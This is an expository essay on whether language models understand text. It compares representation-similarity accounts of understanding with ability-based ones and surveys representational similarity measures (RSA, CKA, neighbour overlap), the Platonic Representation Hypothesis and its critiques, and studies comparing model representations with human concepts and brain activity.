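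The person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it seems to be an example, and suggests that the representation is not sufficient for understanding. Kelp discusses a dyslexic student, whose case suggests that reliability is not necessary. Universities make allowances for such students because they may understand the material without being able to do the tasks that normally demonstrate it.

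Language models can also fail to produce answers that their internal states seem to favour. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small models from 2024 roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and scored them in two ways. The external scores used only the model's word probabilities. The internal score came from a probe that read the model's vectors for the question and answer together. They trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

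They then counted how often each score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe did better than the best external score for all three models, by 40% on average, but by 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list.

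This shows that right and wrong answers can be distinguished better from a model's vectors than from its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model already had the answer, because the probe was applied to vectors computed after someone had supplied the answer. People can likewise recognise names they can't recall. The questions also tested memory for facts, so the result may not apply to understanding a text.

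Moore could answer these examples by separating understanding from our evidence for it. At one point he writes that behavioural tests are necessary "to attribute understanding". If he means only this, the dyslexic student may understand even though an examiner has no grounds for saying so, and the contradiction disappears. But then reliability isn't part of understanding, and Moore would have to accept that the person who misapplies Newton's law understands it.

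Kelp's condition about other skills offers a different solution, which is that the right representation would guarantee success only for someone who also had the other skills the task requires. This works well for the student, since reading quickly is separate from understanding chemistry. It doesn't help much with Newton's law, because applying a law correctly seems to be part of understanding it.

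A more direct fix is to count a representation only if the system uses it in the right way. This excludes the engineer's extra column and probably the person who misapplies the law. It also makes ability part of the definition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons to want a condition like this for language models: a model may not use information that researchers can decode from it, and two models may have similarly arranged representations without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

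### Changing a representation instead of matching one

If use is so important, perhaps the ideal is unnecessary. *Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013) proposes that a person understands a thing if they have a mental representation of it that they could modify in small ways to draw useful inferences about the thing or act on it effectively. The context determines which inferences and actions count.

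The formula for falling objects, EQUATION, shows the appeal of this view, since changing one number adapts it to the Moon. Likewise, a reader who understands Ana's sentence can revise their interpretation of it. If they learn that the bank was a branch office, they can work out that the water came inside. Two readers might start with interpretations equally close to an ideal, even though only one could make this revision.

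A defender of the similarity account could say that the difference must lie in the representations. EQUATION is easy to adapt because it has a separate part for gravity. If the ideal representation has such parts, a system that lacks them is further from the ideal than we would judge from its first answers.

Kelp objects that understanding doesn't require manipulation. He imagines a being that can't draw inferences or make predictions, but doesn't need to because it already knows everything, including what follows from what. Kelp thinks this being understands everything, provided its knowledge is well-connected. The case is less convincing to anyone who doubts that look-up tables understand, because the being resembles an enormous table with all the conclusions filled in. Kelp can reply that the being's beliefs are connected, but it is unclear what connects them if the being can't infer one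 from another.

Wilkenfeld's view is also easier to test, because nobody has to specify an ideal. Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, used it to grade students' and GPT models' understanding of algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. At the lowest of five levels, a student or model can find the answer for 24 and 15 (3). Tasks at higher levels include explaining the method to a beginner and finding which number below 55 makes the method take the most steps when paired with 55 (34). At the highest level, a student or model can say what would happen if the method or the numbers changed. Reid and Vempala note that Wilkenfeld places almost no limits on a representation's internal structure, so in practice they measured abilities.

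Wilkenfeld's later paper *Muddy understanding* (2017) treats accurate representation and the abilities that come with an intelligible representation as separate dimensions, both of which make understanding better. Hubert and Malfatti built their five conditions on this proposal. On such a view, closeness to an ideal contributes to good understanding but can't define understanding by itself.

### Minds unlike ours

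If the ideal is a human reader's representation, a system that understands equally well in a different way will score badly. Beckmann and Queloz take this possibility seriously because language models combine many different mechanisms in parallel, in ways that differ from human thinking. They want to compare the two kinds of understanding without treating the human kind as the standard.

People also reach the same answer in different ways. Suppose two people work out how fast a cannonball is moving after it has fallen for two seconds, or 19.6 metres, without air resistance. One multiplies the time by the acceleration due to gravity. The other calculates the speed from the potential energy the ball has lost. Both get 19.6 metres per second, and they may both understand the fall, although their thinking was quite different.

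Moore replies that he is talking only about human language understanding, "not any possible form of understanding". A low score then means only that a system doesn't understand language as people do. He thought the models of 2022 understood parts of language differently from people. This narrower standard may still be too strict. Moore mentions that people in Western countries associate earlier times with the left and later times with the right, and he proposes testing whether models share this bias. A model without it could still know that Tuesday comes before Wednesday. Similarity alone can't determine which features of human representations matter, so somebody has to decide.

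Another reply takes the ideal from the subject matter instead of from people. Kelp's ideal consists of facts and the connections between them, and a mind of any kind could come close to it. In the cannonball case, his ideal would contain both explanations, so each of the two people has part of it. It would also contain the link between the two explanations, since, as Hubert and Malfatti point out, one can derive the conservation of energy from Newton's law.

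This is harder for a sentence, because what words mean depends on the people who use them, and even lexicographers disagree about the finest senses. The similarity account could allow several ideals and require a system to be close to at least one of them. But if every representation that leads to good answers counts as an ideal, the account is no longer different from an ability account. To keep the accounts distinct, defenders of the similarity account have to say what the acceptable representations have in common besides the behaviour they produce.

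## How is closeness measured, and do different models arrive at the same representation?

The similarity account needs an ideal representation and a way to measure how close a model's representation comes to it. Researchers who compare neural networks have developed several such measures. Some of these researchers also think different networks are approaching a common representation, which could serve as the ideal.

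### Comparing relations instead of numbers

In the earlier toy example, the vector for "bank" after attention was (1, 2.30), with finance as the first coordinate and rivers as the second. Another model might put rivers first, which would make the vector (2.30, 1). The two vectors carry the same information, but the cosine between them is only 0.73.

Nothing in training determines which entry of a vector will represent what. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out that one can multiply a layer's vectors by any invertible matrix without changing the network's output, provided one also multiplies the next layer's weights by the inverse, the matrix that undoes the first. Such a change could swap two entries or rotate the whole space. Two models may also have vectors of different lengths, such as 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, so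 many entries have no counterpart.

Researchers compare how each model relates its inputs to one another. Two maps of a city may differ in scale and orientation, so that every station has different coordinates, and still show the same stations close together. Similarity between two representations is called first-order similarity, and similarity between the patterns of relations within two sets of representations is called second-order similarity.

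Moore's formula compares a model's state for one input with the ideal for that input. A second-order measure needs a set of inputs, so the vector for Ana's sentence can be close to the ideal only in how it relates to the vectors for other sentences. The result depends partly on which other sentences are in the set.

A measure can also ignore too much. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores every invertible change can't distinguish between models once their vectors have at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. This would often happen with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs. They recommend ignoring rotations and overall scale, but not changes that stretch some directions more than others.

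### Three measures

Suppose two models process the same *n* inputs, and input *i* has the vector *x*ᵢ in the first model and *y*ᵢ in the second.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each model, a researcher computes the distance between every pair of inputs and ranks the pairs from nearest to farthest. The score is the correlation between the two rankings:

RSA = corr(rank of *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), rank of *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)), over all pairs *i* < *j*

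A score of 1 means that both models put the pairs in the same order.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, also takes the sizes of the relations into account. The researcher first subtracts each model's average vector from all its vectors. Then *K*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ and *L*ᵢⱼ = *y*ᵢ · *y*ⱼ give two tables of dot products, and

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

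This measure is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as a long list of numbers. Rotating or doubling all of one model's vectors doesn't change it.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the inputs closest to each input. If *N*ₓ(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in the first model, and *N*ᵧ(*i*) is the same for the second, then

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*ₓ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᵧ(*i*)| / *k*

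If *k* is 10 and the models share three of an input's ten neighbours, that input contributes 0.3 to the average.

### Four sentences

The measures can disagree. For example, suppose three models each represent a sentence by a single number that is higher the more the sentence is about money.

| Sentence | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana fished from the bank. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
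| 2. Ducks nested on the bank. | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3. Ben sold fish on the bank. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4. The bank lent Ana money. | 11 | 51 | 11 |

The fourth sentence is much farther from the others in Model B than in Model A. The six distances between pairs of sentences are 1, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 11 in Model A. For the same pairs in the same order, they are 1, 4, 5, 46, 47 and 51 in Model B. Three of the distances are 40 larger, but the ranking of all six is unchanged, so every sentence has the same nearest neighbours in both models and RSA is 1.

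CKA, however, falls. After subtracting each model's average (5 for Model A and 15 for Model B), the numbers are −5, −1, 0, 6 for Model A and −15, −11, −10, 36 for Model B. When every vector has only one entry, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. The products of matching numbers add up to 302, and the squares add up to 62 for Model A and 1,742 for Model B, so CKA is 302² / (62 × 1,742), or about 0.84.

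Model C keeps the original scale but moves the second sentence slightly, so its nearest neighbour is the first sentence instead of the third.

| Compared with Model A | RSA | CKA | Overlap (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 1 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Model B is closer than Model C to Model A by RSA and by nearest neighbours, but Model C is closer by CKA. A and B are equivalent for a later layer that only has to find the most similar sentence, but not for one that has to compute how much more one sentence is about money than another. The similarity account doesn't determine which of these tasks matters for understanding.

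### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues compare photographs and sentences to these shadows, and think that networks trained on either are learning to represent the world that produced both.

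To test this, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed each image, and a language model trained only on text processed the caption. For every pairing of a vision-model layer with a language-model layer, they measured what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared, and they kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, and they left open whether this meant poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise. They had chosen neighbour overlap after finding only a very weak trend with CKA.

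"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why networks would converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Their proof concerns learners that must distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Such a learner ends up with vectors whose dot products equal, apart from a constant,

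PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a* and *b* together) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

If fishing and rivers each appear in one scene out of 100, and appear together in one out of 1,000, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance. Their PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. Because pictures and captions correspond one to one in this world, the pictures occur together as often as their captions do. A vision learner and a language learner therefore arrive at the same table of dot products, up to the constant, and their CKA is 1.

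Real captions leave out much of what is in a picture, and some sentences, such as Huh and colleagues' example "I believe in the freedom of speech", don't correspond neatly to any picture. They found that longer captions gave better alignment, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem.

If the hypothesis were true, the point where models converge would give the similarity account an ideal that doesn't depend on human judgement or favour human ways of thinking. Researchers could find that point by measuring models.

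*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the proposed endpoint is a probability distribution over events, which isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. This is a fair objection to the general statement of the hypothesis. The proof does give a definite target, the table of PMI values, but only for the idealised world.

### How much agreement is due to chance?

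An overlap of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between unrelated models. If the second model picked its *k* neighbours of an input at random from the *n* − 1 other inputs, each of the first model's *k* neighbours would have a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among them, so the expected overlap would also be *k*/(*n* − 1). With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so 0.16 is about sixteen times the chance level for a single pair of layers.

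*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA has a much higher chance level. In a space with very many dimensions, random vectors are nearly all at right angles to each other and about equally far apart. Two unrelated sets of random vectors therefore have almost the same table of dot products, with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else.

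Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA when one model's inputs are in random order:

chance CKA = √(*P*₁ × *P*₂) / (*n* − 1)

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the models' effective numbers of dimensions, which are lower if the vectors vary mostly along a few directions. For random vectors with *d* entries, the formula gives roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*). With 4,096 entries and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.8. The vectors of real models are less evenly spread, so their chance level is lower, but it still tends to rise with width. Larger models are usually wider, so their scores can rise even if their representations are no more similar.

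Depth also inflates scores, because deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. A 32-layer model and a 24-layer model have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 scores will be above average even if the models are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibration. They shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random one, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

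(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.1/0.6, or 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same image-caption pairs as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

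In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern. If every vector is a sum of directions for an input's attributes, two inputs will be near each other when they share enough attributes. Two models could both represent ducks and herons as birds found near water but give those attributes different weights, which would change the distances between inputs more than it changed which inputs were neighbours. In support, they found that the features extracted by sparse autoencoders were often more alike across models than the original vectors.

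They also doubt that calculations about random vectors apply to real models, whose vectors are highly structured. They argue that wider models have more room to keep features apart, so part of the rise in similarity as models get wider may be real. But Gröger and colleagues shuffle the models' own vectors, so their correction doesn't depend on the random-vector theory.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

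An item's nearest neighbour depends on what else is in the set. Among 1,024 assorted images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, and the nearest caption may also describe a vehicle, simply because nothing closer is available. Among millions of images, a vision model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

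*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger sets. The overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With only the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

The chance level falls as well, to less than one in a million for ten neighbours, so 0.008 is still far above chance. But models with identical representations would have an overlap of 1 whatever the size of the set. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models also kept much more of their agreement as the set grew, which suggests that the choice of measure doesn't fully explain the collapse.

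When Koepke and colleagues fixed the number of neighbours at 1% of the items, the overlap stayed stable as the set grew. At 15 million items, this means 150,000 neighbours for each item. The models' representations match on broad categories but not on the finer distinctions within them. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was fairly coarse too.

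Whether overlap rises with capability also depends on this choice. With a million items and ten neighbours, better language models no longer had clearly higher overlap with vision models, but the trend returned when 1% of the items counted as neighbours. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. The newer models did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their overlap did not increase as the 2024 trend predicted. The trend partly continued when capability was measured by tests closer to next-word prediction.

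Missing detail in the captions explains only some of the gap between vision and language models. Researchers gave the models increasingly detailed descriptions of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into categories, and alignment stopped improving at around 100 to 250 words. Measured by RSA, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the level between vision models. CKA gave a higher figure, 83–92%, because a few broad directions of variation dominate that measure. The language models agreed closely with one another even on the order of distances within a category, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98.

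For the similarity account, these results suggest that a common ideal might place a riverside closer to a lake shore than to a branch office. Evidence from vision and language models gives much less support for a common ideal that settles finer comparisons, such as which of two riversides is more like a third.

### Shared links and shared distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a neighbour-based measure, which is local and ignores exact distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on the size of the relations. Their results could differ because one measure is local and the other global, or because only one ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances.

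Their measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build one, a program goes through the pairs of inputs from nearest to farthest and links each pair that isn't already connected through other inputs. For Model A's four sentences, the program first links 2 and 3, then 1 and 2. It skips 1 and 3, which are already connected through 2, and then links 3 and 4. Model B has the same tree despite its stretched distances. A tree on *n* inputs has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two models have in common.

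After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more of these links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. concluded that models converge in how the whole set is connected as well as in neighbourhoods.

They then required the distances to match as well. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link the weight

exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / τ)

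where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two models and τ, which has nothing to do with the calibration threshold, sets how much mismatch they tolerate. If one distance is twice the other, the link counts for 0.5 when τ is 1 but only 0.001 when τ is 0.1.

The tree score kept 83% of its original value at τ = 1 and 35% at τ = 0.1. Neighbour overlap fell almost identically, to 86% and 39%. Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter test always lowers the weights. More significantly, the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. On this evidence, the difference between which inputs a model connects and how far apart it puts them matters more than the difference between local and global structure.

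### Tests of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies seem to conflict partly because they apply tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every set of neighbours. Models A and B show that the reverse doesn't hold. In Huh and colleagues' idealised world, learners pass the strongest test by agreeing on all distances, but the paper's evidence comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest tests.

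Spanning trees and neighbour sets both contain less information than the order of all distances, and in general neither determines the other. But a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The tree score therefore largely measures the same thing as the overlap for one nearest neighbour. In nearly all cases, the models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but it's unclear whether larger models shared more of them. This considerably weakens the tree-based evidence for global convergence.

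Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse in large sets at least partly to the change of scale. With a fixed number of neighbours, a larger set means comparing inputs that are closer together. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, since they also say they are testing finer distinctions. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly fell. A larger set therefore doesn't necessarily lower the score if two models organise the fine detail alike.

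Their strongest criticism concerns calibration. Each pair of layers has its own chance level for CKA, but the calibrated maximum uses a single threshold, which closely follows the highest of these levels. The best-matching layers may have a much lower chance level, but the correction still subtracts that threshold.

Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, and a large model has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the small model now ranks higher, although the large model's best layers may agree well beyond their own chance level. A similar reversal happened in the LLaMA-1 family, where the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it. In the Pythia family, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold, the correlation hardly changed (0.93 before and 0.89 after).

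When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. This seems right, but their results aren't firm evidence for convergence either. Some families had only three sizes. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to their prediction. Huh and colleagues had also limited extreme entries before comparing vectors. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for one family, the middle-layer trends reversed for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

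Unlike Models A and B, real vision and language models don't differ mainly by an order-preserving stretch of their distances. Shi and colleagues looked for a stretch that would turn one model's distances into the other's, and it explained at most about 0.1% of the difference beyond what simple rescaling and shifting explained. The models also disagree about the order of the distances.

An order-preserving difference can arise in theory, though, even if two learners have the same data and as much of it as they need. Shi and colleagues analysed an idealised world similar to Huh and colleagues' and compared two standard training objectives. If a learner with the first objective arrives at a squared distance *D* between two inputs, a learner with the second arrives at

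2(1 − *e*^(−*D*/(2*t*)))

where *t* is a setting of the training. With *t* = 1, squared distances of 1 and 4 become 0.79 and 1.73. The second learner compresses large distances but never changes their order. In simulations with about 17 billion examples, the two learners agreed on the order of all distances among eight inputs in 94 of 96 trials, and their distances still differed. Even in this simple world there are two sets of distances that could be the ideal. To define a single ideal, someone would have to choose a training objective or decide that only the order counts.

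### What if the models share their mistakes?

Huh and colleagues distinguish two claims. The first is that all strong networks represent the world in the same way, which researchers call the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The second is that this shared representation reflects reality. Similarity scores give direct evidence only about the first claim, because they compare models with each other, not with the world.

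As evidence for the second claim, Huh and colleagues report that language models more closely aligned with vision did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that convergence is also compatible with a weaker explanation, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Alignment alone doesn't establish what those structures represent.

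Models can also agree because they have made the same mistake. If thousands of web pages put the source of a river in the wrong mountains, language models trained on those pages may all associate the river with those mountains, and their similarity scores will be high. A model that learned the correct source would be less similar to the others. If we treated the representation that models converge on as the ideal, we would have to say that this model understood the river less well.

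Language models agree most closely with one another, but they are also the most likely to have learned the same errors from the same text. Agreement between vision and language models is less likely to come from shared errors, since photographs don't repeat what web pages say. Their training data still isn't fully independent, because people choose what to photograph and what to write in the captions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences may make models more alike. Vision and language models also agree mostly on broad categories.

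Inferring a writer's meaning from convergence is even harder. Models that don't know the background to the colleague's joke about Ana will probably all place it among sentences about riversides, so they could agree perfectly and all be wrong about what the colleague meant.

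## How close are models' representations to human ones?

Even if models represent a text in similar ways, they may not represent it as people do. Moore proposes a human reader's representation as the ideal. To compare models with that ideal, researchers must first decide what to measure in people.

A model's representation is most naturally compared with the meaning the writer intended, but nobody can measure that meaning directly. A researcher can ask the writer what she meant, but her answer is more text that someone has to interpret. An easier comparison is with the concepts that speakers of a language share, such as what English speakers generally take a riverbank to be like. Psychologists study these by having many people compare or rate words and objects. Researchers can also record readers' brain activity, but the recordings are noisy and don't show which part of the activity is understanding.

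### Comparing 1,854 objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a task in which a person or model is given three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Their 1,854 everyday objects form about 1.06 billion possible trios. They used 4.7 million human choices, which other researchers had collected from 12,340 people, and gave the same trios to two models. The people and Gemini Pro Vision, an early Google model that accepts images, saw photographs of the objects, while GPT-3.5 read short descriptions.

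From each set of choices, a program worked out 66 numbers for every object, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their numbers, and the program adjusts the numbers to predict the choices as well as possible:

*P*(*k* is the odd one out) = *e*^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / (*e*^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + *e*^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + *e*^(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ))

If a duck and a heron have a similarity of 3, a duck and a boat 1, and a heron and a boat 0, the probability that the boat is the odd one out is e³/(e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.1/23.8, or 84%.

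Most of the 66 dimensions were easy to name, with labels such as food, animals or electronics. For GPT-3.5, 31 dimensions correlated strongly (above 0.4) with a human dimension, compared with 42 for Gemini. The models lacked the dimensions people had for red, white, black and rounded things. But they distinguished more finely between kinds of things than people did. GPT-3.5, for example, separated wild animals from livestock.

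The task reveals which features a person or model relies on when nobody has said which ones matter. GPT-3.5 may still have known which things are red, even though it had no "red" dimension, just as people can recognise a vegetable but had no separate dimension for vegetables. GPT-3.5 also had less information, because it was given descriptions of each object in general. Its choices were more like people's when the descriptions were of the particular photograph, including its colours and textures.

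A more serious difficulty for the similarity account is that these dimensions come from the models' answers, not their internal vectors. Du and colleagues compared the two in open models. In Llama 3.1, the similarities inferred from answers had a correlation of 0.55 with the cosines between last-layer vectors. In Qwen2-VL, which accepts images, the correlation was 0.38. Qwen2-VL's answers also matched human similarities much better (0.70) than its vectors did (0.42). Those vectors came only from the part of the model that processes images, so vectors from a later layer might have matched better. Still, how human a model appears evidently depends on whether researchers measure its answers or its internal vectors.

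### Senses and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of words with existing human ratings. The human ratings covered 5,553 words and seven general features, such as size, concreteness and how exciting a word is. For 4,442 of these words, people had also rated how much they experience the thing through each of six senses and through movements of five parts of the body. One question was how much you experience a flower by smelling it. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience it.

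They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. For each feature, they checked whether a model agreed with individual people significantly less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of cases in which the model's agreement was not significantly lower.

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| General | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
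| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Only GPT-4 had any successes on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues also used RSA to compare how people and models arrange the words when all the features of one kind are combined. For the two OpenAI models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for general features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. The gap for movement is therefore fairly consistent, while the gap for the senses depends on the model and the measure.

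Xu and colleagues suggest that texts may describe movement less often, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The rating task is also an imperfect measure of what models represent. A model could rate flowers correctly because it has learned that people smell them, without representing the smell itself, and it could represent something well but misuse the rating scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance. The models may already have had the information and learned how to express it on the scale, or they may have learned it from the ratings. The four models Xu and colleagues tested all date from 2023, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems.

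### Do images narrow the gap?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, were trained on text alone. If images help, the newer models should improve most on features connected with sight. Xu and colleagues measured this connection by correlating people's ratings for each feature with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to imagine and about zero for taste. These correlations explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

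This pattern is better evidence than a general improvement would be, since GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to images. It still doesn't isolate the effect of images. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained only on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may not be necessary for much of the gain.

Du and colleagues' results agree with the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Gemini shared more dimensions with people than GPT-3.5 did, including some for shape, though it still had none for particular colours. Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain activity in people looking at photographs. By one measure, Gemini's dimensions matched this activity about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5's. But the two models came from different companies and received different inputs. Images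 probably do narrow the visual part of the gap, though neither study can determine by how much.

### Predicting brain activity

Researchers most often compare models with brains through a brain-prediction score, or "brain score". Participants read or listen to a text in a scanner, which records activity in thousands of small regions called voxels. The researcher gives a model the same text and records its vectors. Using part of the text, a program finds weights *w*ⱼ that predict the activity of voxel *j* from the vectors. It then applies those weights to the rest of the text:

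*ŷ*ⱼ = *Xw*ⱼ  and  scoreⱼ = corr(*ŷ*ⱼ, *y*ⱼ)

Each row of *X* is the model's vector for the text that goes with one scan, *ŷ*ⱼ is the predicted activity, and *y*ⱼ is the recorded activity. The researcher averages the scores over many voxels.

Brain scores measure how well a model's vectors predict brain activity, but not the reverse. The weights used for the prediction can ignore anything in the vectors that doesn't help, so a model can represent things that the brain does not without lowering its score.

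In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported brain scores for 43 models on three sets of recordings. On one set, GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, predicted all of the activity that any model could predict, given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain predicts words too.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same recordings and found that the results depended on how the earlier study had divided the text. Scans taken close together resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so if some sentences from a passage are used to fit the weights and others to test them, a predictor can do well just by treating neighbouring sentences alike. The researchers built a predictor that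 did only this and contained no information about language. It matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three sets. When they held out whole passages instead, this predictor's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score fell too but stayed higher, and the link with next-word prediction disappeared among models that take context into account.

### How much is sentence length?

Even with a proper division of the text, simple properties can account for much of a brain score. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured this by comparing predictions with and without the model's vectors. In one experiment, GPT-2 XL's vectors explained 3.15% of the variation in brain activity. The length of each sentence and its position in the passage explained 1.47%, and these properties together with the vectors explained 3.40%. The vectors therefore added 1.93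 points, and the simple properties accounted for

1 − 1.93/3.15 = 39%

of what the vectors had explained. In a second experiment the figure was 61%.

Sentence length and position accounted for nearly all of an untrained GPT-2 XL's score at predicting brain activity. The researchers represented each sentence by the sum of its token vectors. The function inside the first feed-forward layer suppresses negative numbers, which gives every token's vector a slightly positive average, so the sum grows with the number of words. An untrained network can therefore predict activity in a brain region that responds to sentence length.

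When Feghhi and colleagues added a fixed vector for each word, the simple predictors accounted for 81% and 90% of the trained model's score. These vectors carry meaning, unlike sentence length, but they are the same in every context. Adding separate vectors for different senses of a word, such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the computer device, raised the figures by only 5 and 2 points. So a high brain score on these recordings is little evidence that a model represents which kind of bank Ana fished from.

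### The reply to the critics

Hadidi and colleagues don't extend their criticism to the whole field. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had divided the text in the faulty way. Larger studies with longer stories often find higher brain scores in models that are better at predicting the next word. A predictor based on position may also capture part of readers' understanding, because in one of the three sets, activity rises from word to word as readers build up the meaning of a sentence.

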